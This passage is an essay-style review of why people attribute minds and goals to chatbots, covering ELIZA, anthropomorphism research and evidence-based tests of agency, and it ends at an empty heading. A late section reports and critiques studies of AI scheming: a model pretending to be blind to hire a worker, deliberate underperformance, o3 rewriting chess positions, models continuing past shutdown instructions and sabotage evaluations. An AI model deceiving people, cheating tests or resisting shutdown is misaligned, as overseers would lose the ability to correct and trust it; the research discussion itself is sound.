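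ELIZA's script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without looking stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, although the program had no such reasons.

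Weizenbaum reported that some people were "very hard to convince" that his chatbot, ELIZA, was not human, but he did not say how many. In a well-known story, his secretary was outraged to learn that he could read the logs of people's conversations with the program. Her outrage doesn't show that she thought ELIZA understood her, since people also want to keep their diaries private.

Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA mainly as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret machines. An outline in Weizenbaum's archive describes planned experiments on people who feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they typed. He never ran them, so the most famous case of people over-interpreting a machine rests on anecdotes.

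Weizenbaum made the testable prediction that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer stops thinking of it as intelligent.

### Knowledge, prediction and company

The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a general theory of anthropomorphism in *On Seeing Human* (2007). Anthropomorphism means attributing human mental states or traits to things that are not human. They traced it to three factors. First, people know more about being human than about being anything else, so this knowledge comes to mind easily, especially when a thing looks or behaves like a person. Second, people want to understand and predict what happens around them, and treating a thing as if it had aims is a quick way to do so. Third, people want company, and may look for it in pets or gadgets when they lack it elsewhere. None of these factors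 requires a special mechanism for detecting agents, such as the hyperactive agency detection device.

Researchers have tested the first factor by giving machines human features. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) reports that Waytz and two colleagues found people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice. The difference appeared in what people reported, their behavior and their bodily reactions. But people might trust a car with a pleasant voice because it seems better made, without thinking that it intends anything.

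Waytz, Carey Morewedge and others tested the second factor in 2010. People anthropomorphised a thing more when the experimenters made it seem unpredictable or gave them an incentive to master it. In another study, anthropomorphising a thing made it seem easier to understand and predict. All three researchers who proposed the theory took part in this work, so independent tests would be especially valuable.

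The third factor, the need for closeness, has had such a test. In 2008 Epley and colleagues reported that lonelier people attributed more mind to gadgets, such as an alarm clock that rolls away from the sleeper. Jennifer Bartz and two colleagues found the same link in 2016 in a larger sample of 178 people. They also found that people anthropomorphised less after a reminder of a close, supportive relationship, which suggests that the need for closeness is a cause. However, anxiety about losing close relationships predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did.

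The questions about gadgets covered intentions and free will as well as consciousness and emotions, so we can't tell from a high score whether a lonely person thinks the alarm clock is trying to escape or thinks it has feelings about being switched off. Studies of AI often have the same problem.

### Intention and consciousness

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two dimensions along which people attribute minds. Agency includes planning, self-control and communication, while experience includes pain, pleasure and consciousness. Someone can believe a chess program plans to trap a queen without believing it enjoys doing so.

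Many surveys about large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, ask about experience. Macrine cites one from 2024 in which Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that people readily attributed consciousness to ChatGPT, and that frequent users did so more. Frequent use may encourage the belief, or people who already hold it may enjoy using ChatGPT more. The survey doesn't show whether people think ChatGPT intends what it writes. In a 2025 experiment by Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Fleming, people's reliance on a language model's advice was related differently to how much experience they attributed to it than to how much agency they did, so researchers can't use one attribution as a measure of the other.

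A 2022 review by Sam Thellman and two colleagues offers more direct evidence about intention. According to Macrine's summary, people regularly attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems that they acknowledge have none. They do this most reliably when a system uses language and responds to their actions.

However, what people say about machines is weak evidence of what they think, because they may talk about intentions only for convenience, as people could when describing Heider and Simmel's triangles. Freire and colleagues point out that grammar adds to the problem, since the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents ChatGPT as a speaker. Polite behaviour can be misleading too. In an experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when they gave it on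 another computer or on paper. They were being polite to the computer, but people can be polite out of habit, without believing that a machine can be offended.

Conversation is a strong cue to agency, even for infants who can't yet talk. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which an adult chatted with a box covered in brown fur, which beeped in reply. When the box then turned, infants aged 12 to 13 months looked in the same direction, as they would follow a person's gaze. Across several such studies, infants treated a thing as an agent more reliably when it took part in a conversation than when it had a familiar shape or could move by itself.

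In adults, the best evidence about particular features of a chatbot concerns its voice. Macrine reports that Michelle Cohn and colleagues tested 2,165 people and found that adding a synthetic voice to a language model raised both anthropomorphism scores and the perceived accuracy of its information. When the model called itself "I", the effect on trust varied with the context. Macrine also lists nine features, including faces, apologies and claims to understand, and gives the expected strength of each one's effect, but most of these are predictions. To test which features make people see intentions in a chatbot, an experimenter would need to vary one feature at a time and ask people what they think the system is trying to do, instead of how human it seems or how much they trust it.

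### Dividing responsibility between user and AI

Researchers also study how people think about AI by describing a harmful event and asking who caused it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about an AI system that made money by hacking into bank accounts. In one version, the user told it to hack the accounts. In another, the user asked it only to make money, and it chose the method. In a third, the AI also chose the goal, because it had worked out that money would increase its influence on society. About 160 people each read one version and rated how much the user and the AI had caused the harm, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

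| Who made the decisions | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and method | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose goal, AI chose method | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose goal and method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants shifted responsibility to the AI once it chose the method, but letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. They seem to have assigned responsibility to whoever decided to break the law, since they did not simply hold the AI more responsible the more autonomy it had.

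When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, participants judged the person more severely than the AI for doing the same thing. When an AI asked for money and a person decided to hack the banks, participants rated the person over 90 as a cause and the AI below 30. They rated an AI that ordered the hacking at about 56, compared with 82 for a human user who gave the same order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse an instruction, and a person as able to act with or without an AI's prompting.

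When the story included a developer who had ignored or skipped safety tests, participants gave the developer much of the responsibility and the user less, but hardly changed the AI's share. Another version split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. If the user had asked only for money, participants held the tool more responsible than the model. The user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user's actions were the same.

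These ratings measure causality and blame, neither of which requires an intention. A storm can cause a death, and people blame faulty brakes for accidents. Some participants did have intention in mind. In the first of the five studies, 26% of the explanations they wrote mentioned intent or foreseeability. But the stories stated that the AI had chosen what to do. The experiments show how people assign responsibility once they accept that description, but do not test whether they would have described the AI that way unprompted.

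### Irony or misunderstanding

If someone says they have eaten fried chicken all day and a friend replies "You ate so healthily!", the friend is probably being ironic, but may have misheard. To recognise irony, a listener has to decide that the speaker said something false on purpose, so recognising irony is a good test of whether people attribute intentions.

Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, showed Mandarin speakers short written dialogues in which some replies didn't fit what came before. They told 30 participants that both speakers were human and 29 that the replies came from somebody's AI companion, but the wording was the same for both groups. Afterwards, participants classified each of these ill-fitting replies as irony, a misunderstanding, politeness or something else.

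| Supposed source of the reply | Irony | Misunderstanding | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 842 | 177 | 102 |
| AI companion | 634 | 455 | 40 |

Irony was still the most common interpretation of the AI's replies, so participants treated the AI as able to mean something other than what it wrote. But they saw a misunderstanding about two and a half times as often as they did with a human speaker. Rao and colleagues conclude that people adopt only a partial intentional stance towards AI, treating it as having beliefs and desires, but less fully than they would a person.

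Some of the difference may reflect how often people expect an AI to make mistakes. Suppose readers think that humans and AI companions are equally likely to answer such a remark ironically, say 10% of the time, but that a human misunderstands it 2% of the time and an AI 7%. Setting other explanations aside, the probability that an odd reply is ironic is

human: 10 / (10 + 2) = 83%

AI: 10 / (10 + 7) = 59%

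Participants' choices between irony and misunderstanding split almost exactly this way, with irony chosen 83% of the time for humans and 58% for AI. They might therefore have thought the AI was just as ready to joke as a person but more likely to make mistakes. Even an AI that misunderstood would have a kind of intention, since it would be trying to pay a compliment. The result is good evidence that people see less ironic intention in the same words when they come from an AI, and weaker evidence that they think an AI has fewer intentions in general.

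Participants' brain activity also differed. About half a second after an unexpected ironic word, scalp electrodes typically record a positive voltage called the P600, which researchers associate with the effort of rejecting the literal meaning. Irony raised the P600 by 0.62 microvolts when the speaker was supposedly human and by 0.35 microvolts when it was supposedly an AI.

This difference is less certain than the statistics suggest. The analysis treats readings from 62 electrodes on every trial as separate observations, more than 260,000 in all, and doesn't allow for the possibility that irony affects some people's brains more than others'. Rao and colleagues take the weaker response to AI irony as a sign that participants attributed less intention. But participants who considered AI more sincere and trustworthy had even weaker responses, which the researchers take as a sign of easier comprehension.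 If a small P600 can also mean easier comprehension, it isn't clear evidence that participants attributed less intention.

Other findings suggest that people do not always attribute less intention to machines than to humans. Rao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rated irony from an older AI system as about as intentional as irony from a human. They also describe a brain-imaging study in which people's ratings did not distinguish a chatbot from a human, although activity in regions used for thinking about other minds differed between the two. Explicit judgements can evidently differ from less deliberate responses.

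### Talk without a living speaker

Macrine, an education researcher, thinks existing theories explain why people attribute minds to chatbots at first but not why they continue after learning how chatbots work. Macrine's explanation, the Embodied Hijack hypothesis, is that the human brain came to infer a living agent from conversation automatically. During human evolution this inference was reliable, because anything that talked fluently, responded to what others said and followed social rules was a living body that had to keep itself alive and could be hurt. Language models can talk this way without such a body, but the brain still makes the same inference.

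People have long encountered voices without a visible speaker in puppet shows, letters and recordings. Macrine replies that each of these still depends on a living person, and that none can keep up a responsive conversation by itself. The hypothesis covers only systems that can do so. This excludes simple chatbots, so the reactions of ELIZA's stubborn users need another explanation. Those reactions suggest that people need far less than the full set of human signals before they start to suppose that somebody is there.

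Older accounts based on the danger of missing a predator predict the most false alarms when evidence is ambiguous. Macrine expects attributions of agency to increase as a system's conversation becomes clearer and more fluent. The three-factor theory also predicts that human-like features will increase these attributions. Macrine differs from it by also claiming that people's responses during a conversation depend on how completely the system reproduces the signals of a living speaker, regardless of what they believe about the system.

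Macrine proposes an experiment to test this. All participants would talk to the same language model, but for some it would only produce text, while for others it would have a voice and call itself "I". The experimenters would tell everyone that the model has no understanding or inner life, and ask them to confirm that they had understood this. During the conversation, they would measure how quickly participants corrected or excused the model's errors, how much they disclosed about themselves and whether they followed its advice. Afterwards they would ask participants directly whether the system has a mind. On Macrine's hypothesis, the voice should change participants' behaviour but leave their answers roughly unchanged. The result would count against the hypothesis if behaviour followed stated beliefs instead, or if the voice did not affect behaviour.

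Macrine published this proposal in August 2026 without any data, and the older studies cited in its support do not test its distinctive claim, that people respond to a mind they deny. Colombatto and Fleming's participants said, when asked, that ChatGPT might be conscious. That is an explicit belief, so it can't support this claim. Cohn and colleagues found that adding a voice raised anthropomorphism scores, but those scores were also explicit judgements, which the hypothesis predicts should hardly change.

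The irony experiment tests the claim more directly, because it kept the words the same and changed only what people believed about their source. Participants' interpretations changed with that belief, and apparently so did their brain responses within a second of reading the crucial word. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the hypothesis in which beliefs don't influence immediate responses. Macrine could fairly answer that the participants were reading other people's dialogues one word at a time, which is very different from a live conversation, and that believing a speaker is human differs from believing that an AI has a mind.

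A positive result in the proposed experiment would leave open whether people see intentions in the machine and whether evolution explains their response. People might confide more in a machine with a pleasant voice because it is more comfortable to talk to, so the experimenters would also need to measure what people think the system is aiming at. The response could also be learned, since almost everyone alive today grew up in a world where only people could hold a conversation. The furry box does not settle whether it is learned, because a one-year-old has already spent a year being talked to. Studying children who talk to machines from infancy might help settle this, since they should be slower than their parents to assume that a fluent speaker is alive if the expectation is learned.

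The answer would affect what to do about mistaken attributions. Reinecke and colleagues suggest "inoculating" students by explaining how language models work and then showing them, for instance, an AI-written analysis of *Hamlet* that discusses a scene Shakespeare never wrote. Macrine expects explanations and disclaimers to have small and short-lived effects, and would instead remove the first-person voice and simulated emotions from the interface. Neither reports a trial. Weizenbaum's view that explanation dispels the magic supports teaching students how the models work. But students could answer questions about language models correctly and still apologise to one, so a trial would have to measure how they behave with a chatbot afterwards as well as what they say about it.

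## Whether an unreliable detector discredits its verdicts on AI

If Macrine is right that the human brain infers a living agent from fluent conversation, people would see agents in chatbots whether or not any were there. Some writers conclude that the impression is worthless. *AI and World Models* (2026), for instance, calls people's ability to read minds "highly unreliable" and blames it for misconceptions about language models. In full, the argument runs:

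1. People judge AI systems to be agents because the systems trigger their ordinary agency detection.
2. That detection is unreliable in such cases.
3. Nobody has independent support for the judgement.
4. The judgement is therefore unjustified.

An unjustified judgement can still be true. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock may happen to be right, but has no good reason to think so.

### The same argument about gods

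Philosophers have long debated nearly the same premises about gods rather than machines. In 2013 Robert Nola argued that the hyperactive agency detection device (HADD) must be untrustworthy because it would have evolved to be hypersensitive. *A further reply to robert nola* (2023) quotes him denying that it is reliable "in the sense of delivering truths most of the time when it operates". He concluded that its unreliability debunks belief in gods.

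HADD gives this argument weak support. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, write that it has drawn several strong critiques and has no supporting evidence. But other arguments of this kind don't depend on HADD. Van Eyghen (2018), in *Is supernatural belief unreliably formed?*, examines five of them, and several have counterparts for AI.

Liz Goodnick argues that natural selection shaped the mechanisms behind religious belief to help people survive and reproduce, not to find the truth. Van Eyghen points out that selection also shaped eyesight and common sense, so the argument casts doubt on nearly everything people believe, including its own premises. The argument would equally discredit the belief that one's neighbour has goals.

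John Wilkins and Paul Griffiths avoid this problem by asking whether true beliefs of a given kind would have helped our ancestors. An animal that is wrong about its surroundings wastes effort or gets eaten, so selection should have kept beliefs about surroundings roughly accurate. They find no similar link for beliefs about gods. There is none for beliefs about machines either, because our ancestors' survival never depended on judging whether a computer had goals. Selection therefore gives no assurance that people's impressions of chatbots are right. But people can learn to judge things their ancestors never met, such as the speed of an approaching car.

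Matthew Braddock argues from the track record of these mechanisms. Monotheists think most of the gods people have believed in don't exist, so he says they should accept that the mechanisms behind such beliefs have often misled people, and suspend judgement about whether those mechanisms are reliable. He concludes that belief in God is unjustified "absent independent evidence". Van Eyghen replies that eyesight once led people to think the sun went round the earth, but we still trust it. He adds that other influences, such as culture, may make up for an unreliable mechanism.

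Another reply is that the mechanism may not have produced the belief. *An Atheistic Argument from Naturalistic Explanations of Religious Belief* asks how anyone could prove that a particular belief came from HADD. Premise 1 of the argument about AI faces the same difficulty. On the basis of hundreds of games she has studied, an engineer may say that a chess program is trying to trap a queen. Even if her detector also fires, the argument doesn't address the reasons she would give.

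### Reliable in some places and not in others

The philosopher Michael Murray compares hearing creaks in an abandoned house with hearing somebody whistle a tune in the hall. Concluding that someone is there is probably wrong in the first case but almost certainly right in the second. The same mechanism may produce both conclusions, so it makes little sense to call it reliable or unreliable without specifying the circumstances.

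The false alarms Maij and colleagues recorded came from moving dots, moving shapes and white noise. A chatbot's replies are legible, and the user can reread them and ask another question. Mistakes about dots, shapes and noise are therefore weak evidence of how well people judge agency in chatbots.

The reactions to ELIZA are more relevant, but the detector's record depends on which cases we count, and language models belong to two groups with different records. People who sensed a mind in a machine, including cars and alarm clocks, have nearly always been wrong. People who sensed one in something that could talk at length about almost anything were nearly always right until a few years ago, because only other people could do that.

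An experimenter can't settle premise 2 by showing people a mixture of conversational systems, some with goals and some without, and counting hits and false alarms. The experimenter would have to know already which systems have goals, and that is the question in dispute. Counting every attribution of goals to a chatbot as a false alarm assumes the answer, just as counting every experience of a god as a misfire assumes that there are no gods to experience. Premise 2 needs other support, and the best available comes from how language models learn to talk.

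### When the cue is an imitation

Black and yellow stripes are usually a good sign that an insect can sting. But hoverflies have similar stripes and can't sting, so someone in a garden full of them shouldn't rely on stripes.

Simple systems developed at Imperial College London mimic human expressions of pain to help train doctors. The expressions are lifelike, but in Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), the philosopher Jonathan Birch sees no reason to think that the systems feel anything. He thinks chatbots are in a somewhat similar position. A system without feelings can draw on human-generated data to mimic the behaviour that persuades people it has them, even if nobody intends to deceive. Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem in YFile (2023), York University's news site.

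This problem doesn't arise with animals. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch points out that nobody has to worry about whether a mouse knows what humans find persuasive, so if it behaves as though it has feelings, the best explanation is that it has them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) likewise argues that language models' behaviour has a competing explanation that animal behaviour lacks, because developers train the models to reproduce the patterns of human conversation.

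These writers are mainly concerned with consciousness, but the same reasoning applies to goals. Bayes' rule shows how, if we write it in terms of odds:

odds of agency after fluent talk = odds before × P(fluent talk | agent) / P(fluent talk | non-agent)

Suppose 95% of agents talk fluently and only 0.1% of non-agents do. Fluent talk multiplies the odds of agency by 0.95 / 0.001 = 950. Someone who started with a 1% probability of agency, or odds of 1 to 99, should now put it at about 91%. But a system that has learned from human text might talk fluently whether or not it has goals. In that case, fluent talk is equally likely with or without agency, so the factor is 1 and the probability of agency stays at 1%.

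The table compares these cases with two others. In one, goals make fluent talk twice as likely. In the other, the system fails a test that 90% of agents and 30% of non-agents pass, which multiplies the odds that it is an agent by 0.1 / 0.7, or about 0.14.

| Evidence | Factor | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent talk, rare among non-agents | 950 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
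| Fluent talk, twice as likely with goals | 2 | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| Fluent talk, equally likely either way | 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Failure on the test | 0.14 | 0.1% | 2% | 13% |

People who discover that a cue is uninformative should return to whatever they had reason to think before they saw it. The detector's unreliability is therefore a reason to suspend judgement if the conversation is the only evidence, but it isn't a reason to deny that the system is an agent, which would take evidence with a factor below 1. Someone who started at 1% may still doubt that the system is an agent, but the reasons for that doubt have to come from elsewhere. The Religious Studies Project's *Reliability and Religion* makes a similar point about gods, which could exist even if an unreliable mechanism produced the belief in them.

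A factor of exactly 1, which would make fluent talk no evidence either way, is also an assumption. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) consider the argument that because language models are trained on human text, we need not credit them with minds. They reply that predicting the next word covers many different tasks. One is completing a syllogism about Socrates, which is a logic problem, and a model may learn to reason by learning to complete such sentences. If having goals similarly helps a system keep a long conversation on course, fluent talk is some evidence of goals.

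Grzankowski and colleagues find the argument more convincing when a model reports conscious experiences, because its training text contains so many such reports. A model can easily copy the sentence "I want to help" for the same reason. Copying is a less obvious explanation when a system completes an unfamiliar task despite unexpected obstacles.

How much imitation matters therefore depends on how a system acquired its behaviour. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024) assume by default that aliens who behaved in sophisticated ways would be conscious, since it would be strange if only humans were lucky enough to be. They drop that assumption for systems designed to mimic the superficial signs of consciousness. Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) add that their arguments don't apply to AI that isn't built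 on mimicry, such as a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. Chatbots are a mixed case if their developers also train them with rewards for completing tasks.

*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) objects that if a machine were indistinguishable from a person in every interaction, nobody could deny its consciousness on empirical grounds alone. Denying it would require assumptions about the machine's origin or inner nature that we don't check when we credit other people with consciousness. But a system's training is an empirical fact, even if it doesn't show in conversation. Training can change how likely the same behaviour would be without a mind, and no such training explains how other people behave.

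### Explaining a belief and refuting it

In *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, Bracanović (2026) thinks that AI ethicists treat too many developments as pressing moral problems. He suggests that this is partly because people evolved to detect too much agency, turn emotionally charged situations into moral ones, and readily spread morally charged information.

Bracanović gives several reasons why ethicists might be prone to the first of these. They see many demonstrations of AI and often use chatbots. As philosophers, they are open to provocative ideas such as artificial moral agents. Their articles frequently describe AI systems as having beliefs and intentions. Even engineers can be susceptible. In 2022, one at Google claimed that the chatbot LaMDA had achieved a form of understanding or awareness.

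Bracanović acknowledges that nobody has studied whether AI ethicists over-detect agency and that the evidence is circumstantial. The language of their articles is particularly weak evidence, since they may describe AI as an agent only for convenience. Over-detection can't explain much of the field's growth by itself, because many of the concerns Bracanović mentions, such as privacy, algorithmic bias and blackmail with faked videos, don't require an AI system to be an agent.

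Bracanović also asserts that today's AI systems "are not agents in any meaningful sense of the word", adding only that they lack intentions, emotions and desires. The psychological explanation can't support this claim, because if ethicists would see agency in AI whether or not it was there, their seeing it is poor evidence either way. Bracanović can call their belief *over*-detection only after showing that the systems are not agents.

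To show that AI systems lack agency, a separate argument about the systems themselves would have to establish that they lack intentions or explain why agency requires emotions. Emotions aren't a requirement in either the minimal account or the standard theory of action. For simplicity, Bracanović uses "agency" to cover everything from goal-directedness to sentience and moral status, but evidence that a system feels nothing wouldn't show that it has no goals.

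One could explain scepticism in a similar way. Some people may deny that machines have minds because they like to think humans are special, and a company may deny it because it would rather sell a tool than something with aims of its own. If such explanations were enough to refute a belief, they would refute scepticism too.

### What independent support would be

Independent support that bears on premise 3 would be evidence that is more likely if a system has goals than if it doesn't, even after allowing for imitation. Successful prediction is one candidate. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". On Dennett's theory, successful prediction is more than evidence, because having beliefs and goals just is being predictable in this way.

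*AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses an artificial agent with the goal of holding a party. Without that goal, little connects the many conversations the agent has during the day or explains how the party comes about. If Dennett is right, an observer who makes sense of the conversations by attributing this goal to the agent has found out what it wants, even if an unreliable impression first prompted the idea.

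Dennett's test is still stricter than a first impression, and ELIZA would have failed it. Someone who thought that ELIZA wanted to understand her would not expect it to treat a nonsense word exactly as it treated "hate", but anyone with the list of keywords and templates could predict its replies precisely.

Many people will object that Dennett's definition makes agency depend on the observer. List shares this worry and instead treats predictive and explanatory success as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. Physicists likewise infer that gravity is real because it explains how things move. List thinks the evidence is especially strong when we can't explain a system adequately without mentioning its goals. On this version, premise 3 is false for any system whose behaviour we can explain well only by mentioning its goals.

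The definition may also be too generous. Grzankowski and colleagues note that chess computers and simple chatbots might count as true believers under such a broad definition. Dennett himself speaks of a chess program wanting to protect its queen. Freire and colleagues interpret the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system really is, and they require independent evidence for claims about the system's intentions. This use of the stance is reasonable, but it gives up the definition that List quotes. The philosopher David Chalmers offers the neutral term "quasi-beliefs" for states that we can attribute based on behaviour, whether or not they are genuine beliefs.

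*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's approach but argues that attributing beliefs can be much harder with language models than with humans or animals. A change in context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and models often treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A person who pretends for an evening that Paris is in Italy will still book a flight to France, but an attribution that predicts a model's behaviour well in one conversation may fail in the next. Dennett could answer that such a model has beliefs and goals only to a limited extent, or only while it plays the role.

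Grzankowski and colleagues argue that saying a model is "just predicting the next word" makes talk of its goals superfluous only if the two explanations compete and the word-prediction one is better. Explaining someone's behaviour by their neurons doesn't usually rule out explaining it by their desires. "It predicts the next word" also fits any reply a model could give, so it doesn't help anyone anticipate a particular one. The claim that a model is trying to find the cheapest flight, however, would be wrong if the model kept choosing expensive ones.

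Looking inside a system can provide evidence that doesn't depend on how human it sounds. Freire and colleagues describe a model that Li and colleagues trained only to predict legal moves in Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered this representation, the model's behaviour changed. This supports attributing something like a belief about the board to the model, but it doesn't show that the model wanted to win. Separate formal tests are meant to measure whether a system is directed at a goal.

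### Missing a real agent

Relying on fluent talk as a cue can also lead people to overlook agents. According to Freire and colleagues, Descartes held that the appropriate use of words or other signs was the only reliable outward indication of thought, and that both animals and machines lacked this ability. If, as in the example of fluent talk, 95% of agents and 0.1% of non-agents talk fluently, silence multiplies the odds of agency by 0.05 / 0.999, or about one-twentieth. Someone who thought a dog had an even chance of being an agent would then lower that chance to about 5%. But the 95% figure describes adult humans. Most animals pursue goals without ever talking, so a dog's silence is hardly evidence that it isn't an agent.

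Doctors have made similar mistakes about patients who couldn't respond. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a woman whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative. When the researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through her home, her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers. They concluded that she had decided to cooperate, which is an intentional act. Her stillness had misled her doctors, and correcting the mistake required a different kind of evidence.

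People could overlook artificial agents in the same way. A program that trades shares may pursue a goal persistently, but it has no face and doesn't chat, so it gives users few of the cues that make them see a mind. Similarly, Birch's *AI Consciousness* warns that millions of users will mistake mimicry for human-like consciousness, but also that AI might achieve a genuine and very alien form of consciousness that current theories are too immature to recognise.

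People who wrongly see an agent in a chatbot may trust it too much, become emotionally dependent on it, or blame it for decisions its developers made. People who wrongly deny that a system is an agent may fail to guard against it when it is pursuing a harmful goal. They may also mistreat it if it has interests, although having goals doesn't by itself show that a system can suffer.

People can suspend judgement about whether a system is an agent and still decide how to treat it, by applying the error-management formula to each decision separately. Suppose a bank is considering extra checks on an AI system that handles payments, and failing to check a system with harmful goals would be 50 times as bad as checking one needlessly. The bank should add the checks if the probability of such goals is above 1/51, or about 2%. Now suppose a legislature is considering whether to let AI systems refuse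 to be switched off, and wrongly granting this right would be 50 times as bad as wrongly withholding it. The legislature should grant it only if the probability that the systems qualify is above 50/51, or about 98%. If both probabilities were 20%, the bank should add the checks and the legislature should withhold the right.

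## Tests of AI agency that do not rely on impressions

The bank and the legislature would each need to know how likely it is that an AI system has goals. Asking people who have watched the system closely may not help, because people who watched animals closely have made serious mistakes about them.

### A horse and a chimpanzee

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired teacher named Wilhelm von Osten showed crowds a horse, Clever Hans, that answered sums by tapping a hoof. Von Osten was sincere, and a commission of experts found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew it and nearly always wrong otherwise. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst found that people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and lifted their heads a little when the count reached the right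 number, and that Hans stopped tapping when he saw them do so. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes the cue as an exhalation of breath, but both accounts agree that people gave it without knowing.

Like Faraday's sitters, the questioners overlooked their own part in the result and attributed it to something else. Hans was an agent, and presumably wanted the food he got for right answers, but people were wrong about what he was doing to get it.

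In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising an infant chimpanzee, Washoe, and teaching her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Many people thought she had invented a name for it, but she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because both were in front of her. Francine Patterson reported that Koko, a gorilla, had learned more than 1,000 signs, and declared in 1978 that language no longer belonged only to humans. Summerfield and colleagues point out that these researchers raised the animals almost as their own children, wrote down the most impressive signing, and didn't work out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. This criticism is somewhat unfair to the Gardners, who ran blind vocabulary tests in which the person recording the sign couldn't see the picture, although those tests only covered naming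 things and not making sentences.

Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to confirm that apes could make sentences. His team recorded more than 19,000 combinations of signs by a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. The data seemed promising at first, because some signs, such as "more", tended to come in a particular position, which habit alone didn't seem to explain. Terrace then reviewed the videotapes and found that teachers had prompted most of Nim's signing with their own signs just beforehand. Nim's longest utterance was 16 signs long, nearly all of them repeated requests for an orange. He could have produced it by signing whatever had worked before until somebody fed him.

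Terrace's first count supported the wrong conclusion, and he found the mistake only when he also examined what the teachers were doing. His case is still often presented as showing that counts are more reliable than anecdotes.

### The dispute over scheming

Summerfield and colleagues, all from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, think that research on AI "scheming" has repeated these faults. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people didn't intend. They don't claim scheming is impossible, and they say the possible danger is a reason to study it more rigorously.

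Their first complaint is about anecdotes. In a famous story, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. It pretended to be blind. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit, and did the browsing because the model couldn't browse the web itself.

Many studies also lack a suitable comparison. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. The models did so, and the researchers warned that models might hide their abilities, but the result is equally consistent with models following instructions. In a study of chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might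 be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might just have been playing badly.

Summerfield and colleagues also consider the theory weak, because researchers haven't agreed on what would count as scheming. Some experiments tell a model to solve as many problems as it can and then shut itself down. If it sometimes keeps going, the researchers report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. If its answers are similarly inconsistent, the shutdown experiment may show only that models handle conflicting instructions inconsistently.

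Finally, they object to wording that implies more than the data support. One study found that models could tell better than chance whether a transcript came from a test, and concluded that models often know when they are being tested. But recognising a test in someone else's transcript is different from noticing that one is being tested.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who worked on several of the criticised studies, welcomed much of this. He agreed that controls are essential for estimating how often a model would misbehave, since researchers can instruct a model to do almost anything. He thought they mattered less for other purposes, because one demonstration can show that a model is capable of something sophisticated, and one violation refutes the claim that a model always follows its rules.

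Hubinger rejected the complaint about wording. Summerfield and colleagues had compared models to an actor who can play a gangster without being one. Hubinger accepted the comparison but argued that the character does have beliefs and desires, so it makes sense to describe them. He added that the most important character is the helpful assistant, which users nearly always meet.

Hubinger is right that one counterexample refutes a universal claim. But it doesn't show that a model intended to break a rule, because the model may have misunderstood the rule. Saying that a character wants something is useful if it predicts what the character does when the story changes, which researchers can test.

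Some work from 2026 partly meets the criticism. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is a technical report on the institute's testing methods. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulating the work that models do inside AI companies, which is more realistic than a dramatic blackmail scenario. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, compares what models did under original and altered conditions and gives rates as well as quotations. These experiments are better, but they don't supply an agreed theory of what scheming is, and a few good examples can't show how much the whole field has improved.

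### Moving the cheese

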